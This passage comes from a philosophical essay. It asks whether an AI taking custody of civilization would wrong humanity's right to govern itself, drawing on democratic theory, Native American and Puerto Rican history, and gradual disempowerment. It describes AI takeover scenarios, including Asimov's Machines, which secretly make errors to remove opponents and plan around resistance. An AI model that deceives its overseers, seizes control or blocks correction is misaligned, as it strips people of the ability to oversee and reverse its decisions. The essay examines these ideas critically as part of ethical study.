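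A demos can also exist for some issues and not for others. Londoners may form one for London's transport but not for religion. Humanity might therefore form a demos for the control of AI without forming one for pensions or schools.

List and Koenig-Archibugi propose two conditions a group must meet to be able to act together. Its members' preferences must add up to a coherent collective view, and the members must agree enough about what is at stake to carry out decisions that some of them dislike. Both conditions can be tested on the 1990s negotiations over an international criminal court. The states that took clear positions fell into three camps, whose preferences were roughly as follows.

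| Camp | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded states | Strong, independent court | Court under the Security Council | Weak court or none |
| Conservative states | Weak court or none | Strong, independent court | Court under the Security Council |
| Restrictive states | Court under the Security Council | Weak court or none | Strong, independent court |

Suppose the camps were of equal size. Two-thirds of the states would then prefer a strong court to one under the Security Council, two-thirds would prefer a court under the Council to a weak one, and two-thirds would prefer a weak court to a strong one. Whichever court was chosen, a majority would prefer another, so the question of what the states wanted as a group would have no answer. This is called Condorcet's paradox, after the French mathematician who discovered it in the eighteenth century.

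The economist Duncan Black found that such circles can't occur if the options can be put in a line so that everyone has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it on either side. People can then disagree strongly about what to do while agreeing on what the disagreement is about. With three options, Black's condition fails only when each one is somebody's last choice, as in the table. List and Koenig-Archibugi suggest measuring a group's cohesion by the share of its members in the largest subgroup that meets the condition. Any two of the three camps meet it together, so the states would have scored two-thirds.

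In July 1998, 120 states voted for a strong International Criminal Court, 7 voted against and 21 abstained. Some concessions and skilful chairing helped, but List and Koenig-Archibugi mostly credit years of discussion, in which the like-minded states hardly used threats or rewards and campaigning organisations gave small delegations legal advice. They conclude that a global demos is not completely out of reach, at least on some issues.

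This is modest evidence about humanity. List and Koenig-Archibugi admit that they use governments' positions as a stand-in for the views of the world's people, which nobody had measured. China, India and the United States, where well over a third of the world's people live, have never joined the court. Agreeing to punish genocide is also easier than agreeing on who may build a superintelligence, which could upset the balance of power between those countries. But the test is only whether people have the capacity to act together, and divided states did come to agree on something important within a few years.

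Valentini's *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?* considers four meanings of the slogan in its title. It could mean that global democracy is undesirable, that it is infeasible now, that it will always be infeasible, or that achieving it would require too great a moral sacrifice. Valentini accepts only that global democracy is infeasible now. When slavery was a dominant practice, nobody could have shown exactly how to abolish it or what would replace it, but abolition was still worth pursuing.

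Koenig-Archibugi (2024) argues in *The Universal Republic* that people could establish a democratic world state and keep it from turning into a despotism. If that is right, or even if Valentini's more cautious view is, an AI that permanently kept humanity from governing itself would take away something people could reasonably hope for.

### Duties without an agent

A critic may still object that humanity cannot have moral standing as a group until it is an agent. Wringe answers a similar objection about duties in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*. Wringe thinks the whole population of the world might have a duty, for example, to meet everyone's basic needs. The objection is that only an agent can have a duty, and the world's population is not an agent.

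The objection is appealing partly because of the principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. But someone who has no cash must still repay a loan if he can go to the bank. Likewise, a group that cannot act today may have a duty if its members can organise themselves so that it can act later. The group does not have to be an agent already, because individuals make it one through their actions.

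The objection also draws on the idea that a duty must be addressed to someone who can respond to it. Wringe accepts this, but denies that the person addressed must be the one who has the duty. If toddlers at a theatre ought not to make too much noise, their parents have to do something about it. In 1945 the German people arguably had a duty to bring Nazi leaders to justice under the law. They had no functioning state to do this, and no individual German could hold a trial. But individuals could help to set up a state whose courts could hold one.

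If humanity can have duties before it is organised, its lack of organisation should not stop it from having rights, at least on the interest theory. Babies, for example, have rights long before they have duties. But on the choice theory, humanity could at most acquire a right by becoming able to choose. List also thinks that a crowd of pedestrians is not responsible for a stampede caused by their uncoordinated movements, but that judgment is about blame for the past, while the duties Wringe describes concern what people should organise themselves to do.

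### Whether humanity needs a shared identity

Miller thinks self-determination requires a collective agent, and that to become one, people need a shared identity as well as a capacity to organise. A shared identity lets them see what others do in their name as partly their own work, and helps them trust one another enough to accept losing a vote. Language, history, symbols and customs do more to create this identity than common political values, which are not enough on their own. Norwegians and Swedes probably had much the same values when they separated in 1905, and ideals such as freedom and the rule of law are too widely shared to tie anyone to a particular group.

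Humanity meets this standard poorly. People speak about seven thousand languages and have no common flag, and the closest thing to one is a photograph of the Earth from space. Miller notes that Kant regarded differences of language and religion as nature's way of preventing a world state, which he feared would be a "graveyard of freedom".

Stilz comes to a similar result without relying on national culture. In *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, Stilz argues that a people must have a shared political will, meaning that its members intend to cooperate politically and accept some common policies about how to do it. They become a people only by working together through institutions and coming to value this. Giving everyone on Earth a vote would not be enough. You don't gain any autonomy when a large group of friends at dinner votes on what you will eat. Stilz also thinks that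 if a world majority decided to merge the Navajo Nation into a larger state against its members' will, the Navajo would have no reason to regard that decision as binding.

This is a problem for the whole argument. Stilz's associative view is one of the best defences of premise 1, because it explains what Libyans would lose even if France governed them justly. But on the same view humanity is not yet a people, so it cannot have the Libyans' complaint. Renzo's account has a similar problem, because it protects only people who are committed to making decisions together, and few are committed to doing so with all of humanity. Gadomski's account is easier to extend to humanity, because it requires only that a group feel another group's power over it and seek to resist. AI custody could put all of humanity in that position at once.

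Miller's own criticism of Stilz's earlier work provides a reply. He argues that self-determination can't be valuable only where it already exists, because then nobody would have a reason to begin it. He is thinking of groups like the Scots, who already have a distinct identity and want to govern themselves. But if the value of self-government doesn't depend on already having it, humanity's lack of common institutions isn't enough to show that it can't hold a right to govern itself.

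Colonial history also shows that a common identity can form after foreign rule begins. Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo people shared no government until Britain merged its northern and southern territories into Nigeria in 1914. The UN later treated the inhabitants of such colonies as peoples, within borders that Europeans had drawn. If foreign rule can turn strangers into a people with a claim to independence, AI rule might do the same for humanity. But if humanity became a people only by resisting the AI, the distinct wrong to humanity as a group would begin some time after the takeover, and might never begin if the AI was popular.

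Someone could avoid these difficulties by treating humanity's claim as more basic than the claims of peoples. The revolutionary Anacharsis Cloots, whom Koenig-Archibugi discusses, told France's National Convention that humankind as a whole was the only legitimate sovereign. Among contemporary theorists, Arash Abizadeh holds that separate democracies derive their self-determination from that of the global demos. The Navajo example is a good reason to doubt this, since the Navajo's claim to run their own schools does not seem to depend on the rest of the world.

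Premise 2 doesn't need such a strong claim. The Navajo could have a right to govern their schools while humanity had a right to govern matters common to everyone. In 1945 the Fifth Pan-African Congress, whose leaders included Kwame Nkrumah and Jomo Kenyatta, demanded independence for Black Africa subject to "inevitable world unity and federation". These leaders were fighting for the self-determination of particular peoples and evidently thought it compatible with some form of world government.

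### Four possible holders of the right

If AI custody violates a right of self-government, the right could belong to any of the following.

1. **Humanity as an organised agent**, with institutions through which it forms and acts on its own judgments.
2. **All persons jointly**, whether or not they have any institutions in common.
3. **Each existing people separately**, such as the Kenyans and the Swedes.
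4. **A global demos that could still be formed**, if people came to organise themselves democratically on common matters.

In the original case, Kenyans and Swedes can each complain that the AI has taken over decisions that belonged to them. A narrower takeover is a better test of whether humanity as a group also has a complaint. Suppose the AI leaves every state in full control of its domestic affairs, including its energy supply. It decides only what no state could decide alone, such as the terms on which people may settle other planets and whether the world keeps building more advanced AI. *On visions of a good future for humanity* raises a similar possibility, that an AI might at first leave people free to decide matters that are less important to it.

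Peoples have much less to complain about in this case. Kenya was never entitled to decide how everyone else would settle Mars, and Sweden's parliament could never have halted AI research in California and Shenzhen. If peoples have rights only over their own affairs, the AI has taken almost nothing from them, although it now decides most of civilization's long-term future.

But each people has lost some influence over its relations with others. Before the takeover, Kenya could propose a treaty on AI, refuse to sign one, or join with other African states to demand better terms. Kenyans are now in a similar position to the citizens of Kant's defeated state, but their complaint is milder because the AI controls only some of their foreign relations.

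Their complaint also concerns more than Kenya. Suppose a bailiff locks twelve jurors out of the jury room and delivers a verdict in their place. Each juror can complain of losing a vote, but the votes mattered because the jury had a decision to make. Similarly, Kenya and Sweden have each lost a voice in decisions that belonged to neither of them. One could say that all the world's peoples jointly held the right to make those decisions. But that would already be a right of a larger group, with peoples as its members, and it would do little for individuals whose governments never let them speak.

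If the right belongs only to humanity as an organised agent, even the original takeover does not violate it, because no such agent exists. An AI would then violate humanity's right if it seized power a year after the founding of a democratic world federation, but not if it did so a year before. This would give an unscrupulous AI a reason to seize power before a federation could form. It is hard to believe that whether a wrong was done could depend on this timing, particularly if the early takeover prevented the federation.

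Even in the narrower case, all persons jointly can have a complaint. The AI has permanently excluded them from decisions in which they have a common interest, even though they have no organisation to lose. Whether this violates a right depends on how strong the interest is. Most people rarely think about Mars, and an opponent could say that they really just want such matters handled well. This objection is less convincing about the future of AI, which will affect nearly everyone's work and safety. On Raz's account, even a fairly weak interest in each person could support a joint right when billions share it, but the account doesn't specify how strong each person's interest must be.

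People alive now can lose the chance to form a global demos, even though a demos that doesn't exist yet cannot itself be wronged. If a general cancels a country's first election, he wrongs the voters rather than the parliament they would have chosen. Living human beings are therefore better understood as the holders of the right, and the possible demos as part of what they have a right to. Their joint right would be to remain able to decide common matters together.

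For humanity to hold this version of the right, people must have some real capacity to organise themselves, even if they never use it. Humanity doesn't have to be conscious, have a government or be a people in Miller's or Stilz's sense, so this version requires less than the others. If people had every chance to organise and preferred to leave the governance of space and AI to treaties between states, that would be their decision. An AI that imposed the same arrangement would take that decision away from them. Human rulers could also violate the right, for example if two powerful states permanently divided the solar system between themselves.

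Who holds the right also determines what the AI would have to do to avoid a wrong. If only peoples hold it, the AI could return domestic affairs to each state, keep control of space and the future of AI, and owe humanity nothing. Even the original takeover would have wronged many separate peoples rather than humanity as a whole, so the conclusion that AI custody wrongs humanity would be false.

If all persons hold the right jointly, AI rule can wrong humanity without there being any victim besides those persons. A couple is wronged in this way when someone takes the house they own together, since neither of them owns it alone. The wrong to humanity would likewise not be a sum of wrongs to individuals, because no individual had a right to decide the future of space or AI. The corporate conception, by contrast, would require the wrong to be done to the species as an entity with a life of its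 own. Whether the AI violates the joint right also depends on how far people were able to decide such matters together before it took over.

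## What control humanity has had, and what would count as losing it

According to Premise 3, humanity has some control over its future that AI custody would take away. Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) contains a famous denial of this. Four computers called the Machines run the world economy in 2052. Stephen Byerley, the elected World Co-ordinator, notices small errors, such as too much steel and a canal two months late, and suspects sabotage by a society that opposes the Machines. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that the Machines are making the errors themselves to remove their opponents from influential jobs. Ignoring the Machines' instructions doesn't defeat them either, because they allow for disobedience in advance. Byerley protests that mankind has then lost its say in its future.

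"It never had any, really," Calvin replies. Climate, war and economic forces that people did not understand had always decided humanity's fate. The Machines understand these forces and want humanity to do well. If Calvin is right, people under AI custody have lost no control over civilization's course, because their ancestors had none, and they may have gained a competent manager.

### The case that nobody was in control

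Much historical evidence supports Calvin's view. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) suggests that competition has mostly determined the future so far. An innovation that gives its users an advantage tends to spread, whether or not anyone wants its consequences. Japan's rulers largely did without firearms for more than two centuries, until the threat of Western colonisation after 1853 forced them to take guns up again. Farmers could feed larger populations than hunter-gatherers could, and gradually killed them off. Humanity never collectively decided to adopt agriculture, and people who disliked it could not have stopped it. States that did not industrialise fell behind those that did.

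Humanity also has no central authority to make its decisions and no explicit aims to guide them, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out. Whatever goals humanity has emerge from billions of people arguing, trading and copying one another.

Where anyone did control events, it was usually a small group rather than humanity as a whole. The United States and Russia own nearly nine-tenths of the world's nuclear warheads. Five countries can each veto a resolution of the UN Security Council. By late 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied an estimated 88 per cent of the language-model services that businesses bought for use in their own software. A maize farmer in Malawi has no vote on what any of these countries or companies does. She could reasonably ask what she would lose if an AI took these decisions away from people in Washington, Moscow and San Francisco. On this view, the AI would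 take power from a few people, and the rest of humanity would only have a different ruler.

### What control would be

Whether humanity has ever had control depends partly on how strictly control is defined. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines it as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not inevitable, and to achieve them reliably. For humanity, this means being able to collectively set and reset the goals that determine its future. It does not require command over every detail, just as a shepherd with a good dog can control the flock without directing each sheep.

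By this standard, Calvin asks too much. A farmer whose harvest depends on the rain still decides what to plant, and can plant something else next year if the crop fails. If being in control required mastering every outside force, no person or country would ever control anything. Denmark doesn't master every outside force, yet nobody concludes that it has no self-government for an invader to take.

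The paper's best example of human control is the repair of the ozone layer. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in fridges and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main gases by the end of the century. In 1990 they decided this was too little and agreed to stop using them altogether. Every member of the UN has since joined, and the layer is slowly recovering. People set a goal, acted on it and changed it when they learned more, which matters because the definition includes resetting goals as well as setting them.

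The ozone layer was an unusually easy problem, however. A few companies made most of the gases, and they could develop substitutes at a bearable cost. In 1992 governments also agreed to keep greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a safe level, but the world now emits over 50% more carbon dioxide than it did then. Humanity is evidently better at setting goals than at achieving them. Some of the governments that agreed to save the ozone layer had also never given their own people a say. The ozone example therefore supports only the modest claim that human institutions can sometimes change the world's course on purpose.

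### Having control, using it and being able to build it

People can have control without using it. A country that hasn't amended its constitution for decades still has the power to do so. People can also lack control but be able to create it. No institution can now decide on humanity's behalf who may settle Mars, but people could create one.

The history of farming and firearms is mainly evidence that people have rarely exercised control over civilization's course. It is weaker evidence about how much control they could exercise now, and very weak evidence about how much they could develop. The first farmers had no writing and did not know that other continents existed, so their failure to coordinate with the people there is unsurprising.

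Clarke and Whittlestone supply some of the best evidence for the objection, but they still think humanity has something to lose. They think advanced AI could end humanity's potential to gain control over the future if it had different goals and was capable enough to take over. AI might also increase human control, for example by helping rival states make promises that each side could trust, and so escape arms races that none of them wants. In that case, a takeover might come just as people were about to gain more control than they had ever had. Clarke and Whittlestone add that more human control would not necessarily make the future better, since this would depend on whose values prevailed.

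Losing a chance of control is different from losing control, so premise 3 should say that humanity has a little control over its future and some chance of building more, and that AI custody would take away both. This version is enough for the argument. A girl born into slavery has never been free, but that does not excuse her owner for keeping her enslaved.

The chance has to be real, though. The Montreal Protocol and the negotiations over the International Criminal Court are evidence that people can act together globally, at least on some issues.

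### Blind forces and a ruler that resists

Calvin also overlooks that the Machines, unlike the forces that used to govern people, plan around resistance. They predict who will disobey and correct for it, and they move their opponents into jobs where they can do no harm. Nothing like this happened when the Dutch built dykes against the sea. People can gradually learn to predict the weather or the trade cycle and protect themselves, but they cannot gradually learn to govern themselves under the Machines, which would foresee this and prevent it.

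Competition between states falls in between. Rivals respond to one another's plans, as Japan discovered, but they can also make agreements. No rival has ever been strong enough to prevent every agreement between the others, but an AI with custody of civilization would be.

The charge that only a few people have control is largely correct today. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* stresses that any statement about control has to specify who has it and at what level. A farmer in Malawi has almost none over nuclear weapons. But people excluded by other humans have often gained a share of control. When 51 countries founded the UN in 1945, about 750 million people, nearly a third of the world's population, lived in territories that others ruled. The UN now has 193 members, and fewer than two million people live in the territories it still lists as non-self-governing.

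Powerful humans also die. Francisco Franco ruled Spain for 36 years, and within two years of his death Spaniards voted in a free election. Clarke and Whittlestone point out that AI systems, unlike humans, could reliably pursue the same goals for a very long time. The farmer would therefore lose little influence on the day of the takeover, but she would lose the prospect that her grandchildren might have more, which the last eighty years gave her some reason to expect.

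### Why rulers have needed the people they ruled

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments, markets and cultures have stayed roughly in line with what people want because they need human work and thought to function. People exert some of their influence explicitly, by voting, going on strike and boycotting companies, but much of it is implicit and comes from this dependence. Even a dictatorship needs workers it can tax, clerks to run its offices and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

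On this account, which draws on Charles Tilly's work, governments became more responsive partly because they needed their citizens' money and labour. States that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. "Rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and hardly tax their people, have less reason to listen to them and can buy the loyalty of the army and the richest families. Markets depend on people too. In the United States, wages make up about 60 per cent of national income and consumer spending about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies make what people want largely because people have money to spend, and most people have that money because companies need their work.

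Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI could remove this need without seizing power. Companies that let AI systems do the work and make the decisions outcompete those that keep people in charge. As wages shrink, governments come to depend on taxes from AI profits, much as rentier states depend on oil. Automated police and soldiers do not refuse orders. Ministers still sign the laws, but they rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass and what the existing ones mean. Elections continue, but their results have less and less effect.

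Efforts to repair one institution may weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a generous income. This replaces lost wages, but people now depend on a state that no longer needs them. Humans could lose influence without any AI plotting against them, because companies and governments adopt AI when their rivals do. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss could be "effectively irreversible".

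This account strengthens premise 3 by identifying a form of human influence that the objection leaves out. Even people who have never voted may have had some hold over their rulers. But this is much less than self-government. Villagers who hide their grain from a tax collector limit what he can do without deciding anything about their village's future. Responsive government also does not depend only on rulers' need for their people, because institutions can outlive the conditions that produced them, at least for a time. Norway earns enormous sums from oil and is still a democracy, probably in part because it was one before it found the oil.

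Kulveit and colleagues compare humanity's possible position with that of Indigenous cultures in North America. Indigenous artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, and in some ways their cultures are flourishing, but those cultures have little influence on the countries around them. These peoples' political history is a closer parallel to AI custody, because they have kept their own governments while another government could overrule them.

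### Native American nations

In the 1820s the Cherokees had a written constitution, a legislature, courts and a newspaper in their own script. The state of Georgia wanted their land and passed laws to abolish their government. The Cherokees asked the US Supreme Court to stop Georgia from enforcing those laws. In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that they were a distinct political society, capable of governing itself. But he held that they were not a foreign state and so could not bring the case. If they had rights, he wrote, his court was not the place to assert them. He called the Native American peoples "domestic dependent nations" and compared their relation to the United States to that of a ward to a guardian.

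A year later, in a case that a missionary brought, the court did rule that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. The army still forced most of the Cherokees to move west in 1838, and thousands died.

The nations that survived continued to deal with crime among their own members. In 1881 a Lakota man named Crow Dog killed the chief Spotted Tail, and their families settled the matter by custom, with money, horses and a blanket. The Supreme Court ruled that federal courts could not also punish Crow Dog. Congress responded with the Major Crimes Act of 1885, which lets federal courts try tribal members for serious crimes against one another on tribal land. The Supreme Court upheld the act a year later in *United States v. Kagama*, recognising Congress's "plenary power" over the tribes, meaning power with hardly any limits. *The Court's Blush* (Schulzke, 2025) notes that some would say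 the court created this power.

The reasoning in *Kagama* resembles the League of Nations' later case for tutelage. Justice Neil Gorsuch (2025), in *Veneno v. United States*, recounts that the judges could not find the power in the Constitution's clause on trade with the tribes, so they relied on the tribes' weakness. They reasoned that Native Americans were "wards of the nation", so Congress had a duty to protect them and therefore the power to do so. Gorsuch, dissenting from the court's decision not to reconsider *Kagama*, thinks this doctrine should make the court blush.

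*Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, describes an 1892 agreement under which the Kiowas, Comanches and Apaches were to give up about two million acres for two million dollars. The tribes soon complained that federal agents had defrauded them and that too few men had signed, since an 1867 treaty required the consent of three-quarters of the adult men. In 1903 the Supreme Court refused to examine either complaint. It held that Congress could override a treaty by passing a law, and it presumed that Congress had acted in good faith. If the tribes had been injured, they would have to ask Congress for a remedy.

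Native Americans have since gained other means of resisting. In 1924 Congress made all those born in the country US citizens, although some states kept them from voting for decades. According to EBSCO's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock*, courts have never overturned the 1903 decision, but later rulings have limited what Congress may do to tribal property. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that Congress's power over tribes must come from the Constitution, though Justice Gorsuch thinks the Court still has to apply this principle to *Kagama*. Many tribes now run their own courts.

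Tribes have also persuaded Congress to reverse some of what it did to them. In 1954 Congress voted to end its recognition of the Menominee tribe in Wisconsin, and their reservation became an ordinary county in 1961. The Menominee campaigned against this for years, and in 1973 Congress restored its recognition of the tribe.

### Puerto Rico

Puerto Rico, which the United States took from Spain in 1898, has more of the institutions of a modern state than most tribes have. Its people elect a governor and a legislature under a constitution they approved in 1952, after which the UN removed the island from its list of non-self-governing territories. They are US citizens, but residents of the island cannot vote for president, and their only representative in Congress cannot vote on the final passage of laws.

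Two events in June 2016 showed who held final authority over Puerto Rico. The first was the Supreme Court's decision in *Puerto Rico v. Sanchez Valle*. Two men had pleaded guilty in federal court to selling guns illegally, and Puerto Rico wanted to prosecute them for the same sales. American law allows a second prosecution of this kind only by a separate sovereign. The court held that Puerto Rico was not one, because its power to prosecute came originally from Congress. A Native American tribe can bring such a prosecution, because its power to punish its members is older than the United States.

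Three weeks later, with the island unable to pay debts of about 70 billion dollars, President Obama signed a law that created a financial oversight board. The president appoints its seven voting members, mostly from lists drawn up by congressional leaders. Puerto Rico's governor may attend its meetings but not vote, and neither the governor nor the legislature may supervise it. The board can replace the island's budget with its own and ask a court to cancel laws that conflict with its financial plan. In 2022, for example, the legislature restored some protections for workers, and a federal judge annulled the law the following year at the board's request.

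Puerto Ricans could sue the board, lobby Congress, or move to Florida and vote there, but they could not vote the board out. Under the law, the board closes once the island can borrow at reasonable rates and has balanced its budget for four years in a row. In 2020 a narrow majority of the island's voters asked for statehood, which would have given them full representation in Congress, but Congress did not grant it.

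### Four tests for losing control

The first question about any such arrangement is who has the final say. Everyday practice may not reveal this. The Lakota had long settled killings among themselves, and Puerto Rico's legislature had written its own budgets for decades. Congress's power to overrule them became clear only when it disagreed with them. A long period in which an AI never interfered would therefore be poor evidence that people were still in control. It also doesn't matter whose power came first. In American law the tribes' authority is original and Puerto Rico's comes from Congress, but Congress has overruled both.

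No group decides everything that affects it, and a group loses control of its future only if somebody else decides the matters that largely shape that future. A French town cannot print money, for example, but few of its residents feel oppressed as a result. Control also depends on who sets the limits of a group's powers. If another body can set them, the group has less control than a list of its current powers would suggest. Congress put serious crimes by Native Americans on reservations under federal authority in 1885, and did the same with Puerto Rico's budget in 2016, without needing the consent of the people affected in either case.

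Thirdly, arrangements differ in whether people can reverse them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* borrows an idea from the mathematics of stable systems, where some disturbances die away and others grow. Everyone loses control of something now and then, so the paper treats the ability to recover as much more important than avoiding every failure. The Menominee recovered their status after twelve years, but the Cherokees never recovered their land in Georgia, even though the Supreme Court ruled in their favour. The difference suggests that recovery requires both a right to complain and some leverage over the ruler, such as votes, public sympathy or work that the ruler cannot do without.

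Finally, later generations may or may not be able to reopen the question of who decides. This differs from reversibility, because an agreement might let the people who made it withdraw within twenty years and allow nobody to withdraw after that. Every generation does things that its descendants cannot undo. Hunters killed the last great auks in the 1840s, but that removed only one option and left later people free to choose among the rest. If later generations cannot reopen the question of who decides, they lose the power to choose, not just one option. Even Germany's Basic Law, which forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, allows the German people to replace it with a new constitution.

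Together, these tests define more exactly what Sienicki and Sienicki call permanent disempowerment. Humanity has lost control of its future when people no longer have the final say over what largely shapes it and cannot get that say back, and later generations have no way to raise the question again.

### The tests applied to AI custody

In the original case, the AI makes the final decisions on energy, weapons, research and access to space, and on whether anyone may build another AI. These matters shape civilization's future more than the tram lines and pensions that people still control. The AI also decides which matters people control. If it decided next year that pensions affected the energy supply, it could take them over as Congress took over murder trials, and the parliaments could only ask it to reconsider.

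The tribes in the *Lone Wolf* case had the same recourse, but they were appealing to Congress, whose several hundred members disagreed with one another, needed votes and eventually died. The tribes' descendants could win over new members, or persuade a judge like Gorsuch that the old rulings were a disgrace. An AI might have no opposition party and no successors. It would not need human labour, so a general strike would put no pressure on it. It might still be open to persuasion, and an AI that cared about people might change its mind more readily than Congress did. But a people that can recover its powers only if the ruler agrees has not kept the last word. Custody of this kind meets every part of the definition, both for people who saw the takeover and for those born two hundred years later.

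Changing one feature of the case at a time shows which features matter most. Suppose an AI takes over during a nuclear crisis and hands all power back after thirty years, with human institutions in working order. Humanity has suffered a long setback but has not lost control for good, because people have regained final authority. But the AI's promise beforehand to return power would give people little assurance, because nobody could enforce it.

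Suppose an AI that nobody can remove does nothing except prevent nuclear war and the release of engineered diseases. People have permanently lost the final say on these two matters, but most people want both prevented anyway, and they still decide the direction of civilization. The loss is small as long as the AI is limited to these two tasks. If it can take on others on its own, people have much less control than they appear to have, even if it never does.

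By contrast, an AI that ran every power station and laboratory on Earth but reliably deferred to human decisions would leave people in the shepherd's position, as long as they still understood enough to know when to overrule it.

The slow process that Kulveit and colleagues describe fits the tests less neatly, because there may be no ruler who makes the final decisions. Thousands of AI systems run companies, ministries and news services, each doing roughly what its owner asked. No AI vetoes parliaments' decisions, but laws that would slow the systems down fail to pass or have no effect. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues more generally that humans can lose control without an AI gaining it. If people and their descendants can no longer change course, humanity has lost control as completely as in a takeover. Even if an AI seized power at the end of this process, most of the loss would already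 have happened through millions of separate decisions, many of them reasonable.

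## Who would be answerable, and whether consent could excuse it

Premise 4 is that someone is answerable for taking control of humanity's future, and that no valid consent excuses it. An earthquake wrongs nobody, so a complaint about AI custody needs a wrongdoer, who might be the AI itself or the people who let it take control. But if humanity lost control through millions of separate decisions, many of them reasonable, it might be impossible to name anyone who had wronged it.

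### Whether an AI can do wrong

An AI that runs the world's power stations and stops rockets from launching easily counts as an agent in List's sense, because it acts to achieve goals. A fox that takes a farmer's hens is also an agent in this sense, but it wrongs nobody. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Philip Pettit say that to be responsible for what it does, an agent must also face a morally important choice, be able to judge the options in moral terms, and have control over which one it takes. They devised these conditions for companies and states, and List has since compared such groups with AI systems.

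An AI capable of running civilization would not have a fox's excuse for taking hens, which is that it can't understand they belong to somebody. The AI could read the speeches of independence leaders and predict better than any pollster who would object to its rule and why.

Whether the AI has enough control to be answerable is a harder question. In one sense it does, because it can let the rockets launch whenever it chooses. But if its aims give no weight to human self-government, it may treat people's objections only as evidence of who is likely to resist. Similarly, some psychopaths seem to know that other people think theft is wrong, but this gives them no reason not to steal. Philosophers disagree about whether it is fair to blame them. Even so, a psychopath who takes your wallet has violated your right to it, because he knew it was yours and could have left it alone, as he would have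 if a policeman had been watching. An AI could likewise wrong humanity without deserving blame.

Someone might object that only a conscious being can wrong people, so an AI without conscious experience cannot. List thinks that companies such as BP can deserve blame without being conscious. The objector can reply that whatever grasp of right and wrong BP has comes from its conscious members, and that an AI has no such members. This question is unsettled, so resting premise 4 entirely on the AI's guilt would be unwise.

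International law places no duties on AI systems, but that matters less. The East India Company was a trading company when it took over the collection of Bengal's taxes in 1765, and it ruled much of India until 1858. Indians already had a complaint about foreign rule before the British Crown replaced the company.

Whether the AI is a wrongdoer matters to people born long after the takeover, when the engineers who built it have died and their companies have closed. If the AI is only a cause, a girl born eighty years later lives with the results of a wrong done by people who have since died. If the AI can do wrong, it wrongs her each day it refuses to give up control. Stilz argues that the wrong of colonialism lies in a continuing relationship, and this view fits custody well only if the AI can be a party to such a relationship.

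### The people who take the risk

An engineer who knowingly builds a weak dam above a town wrongs the townspeople, even though the water that drowns them does not. In *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which governments avoid a race to build superintelligence, AI Futures Project expects companies to build AI systems smarter than humans within one to ten years, and thinks the race between these companies could easily kill everyone. Its best guess is that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind understand this and are going ahead anyway, perhaps because they see themselves as the lesser evil.

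If that is true, these executives are gambling with something that belongs to everyone. Because they are members of humanity rather than outsiders like the French in Algeria, they resemble a husband who stakes the family's house at cards without asking his wife. He wrongs her even if he wins, because the house was not his alone to bet. If he loses, he is answerable for the loss, whoever ends up living there. By this comparison, developers could wrong humanity as joint holder of a right, even if the AI they built turned out to bear no responsibility itself.

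People impose risks on one another all the time. Drivers might kill pedestrians, and nobody asks pedestrians for permission. But each trip carries a tiny risk, most people benefit from roads, and voters can lower the speed limit. The risk from advanced AI is much larger. As Rodriguez and Cox report, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if governments adopt his own cautious plan, though he thinks every alternative is worse. He compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone, and the odds are similar, since a revolver with one bullet in six chambers fires about 17 per cent of the time. People may perhaps take such a risk with their own lives, but they may not impose it on others, however large the benefit.

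Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in 2016 that if he weren't involved, he would ask why these people "get to decide what happens to me" (quoted in Torres, 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*). He was describing a plan to let much of the world elect representatives to a new governance board, which OpenAI never set up.

The developers' best defence is that somebody worse would otherwise build powerful AI first. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, attacks this defence in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). SURA, or "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", is the proposal that employees who think their AI company is reckless should resign and explain why to the press and governments. The essayist Scott Alexander opposes this and wants to keep open a plan in which the more careful companies build powerful AI as far ahead of their rivals as they can, then use the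 lead to make it safe. Buterin thinks this plan amounts to the same thing as openly wanting one's own side to win, because in both cases a small group trusts itself with a dangerous technology and speeds up its development.

Alexander's reasoning could still be sound for a particular company. If a reckless rival would build the same system next year, a careful company might lower the risk to everyone by building it now. But each company can say this about the others. If that excused all of them, it would also excuse four drivers racing past a school, since each could say the other three would have raced anyway. A company has a stronger excuse if it has tried to get all companies, including itself, stopped from building the system. Even then, on Renzo's view of overriding a people's right for good reasons, the company may owe the public something afterwards.

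Governments could stop laboratories from building an AI ruler that no one can control. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, which arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that no state may knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights. A government seems to breach this principle if it knows that a laboratory on its soil may produce such a ruler and does nothing. An elected government can accept some risks on behalf of its own citizens. But Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, and their Congress would have no authority to accept this risk for Kenyans.

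Premise 4 is weakest where humanity loses control gradually. A hospital that lets AI plan its staffing has not taken control from humanity, and neither has a ministry that copies it. In List's example, a crowd of pedestrians is not responsible for a stampede that nobody intended. But a stadium announcer who saw the crush forming and said nothing would be answerable for failing to warn the crowd. Officials who could organise a response have been in a rather similar position since Kulveit and colleagues published their warning in 2025. If Wringe is right that people can have a duty to organise themselves, these officials are answerable for failing to prevent the loss of control, though this is a lesser charge than taking control from humanity.

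### Asking the public

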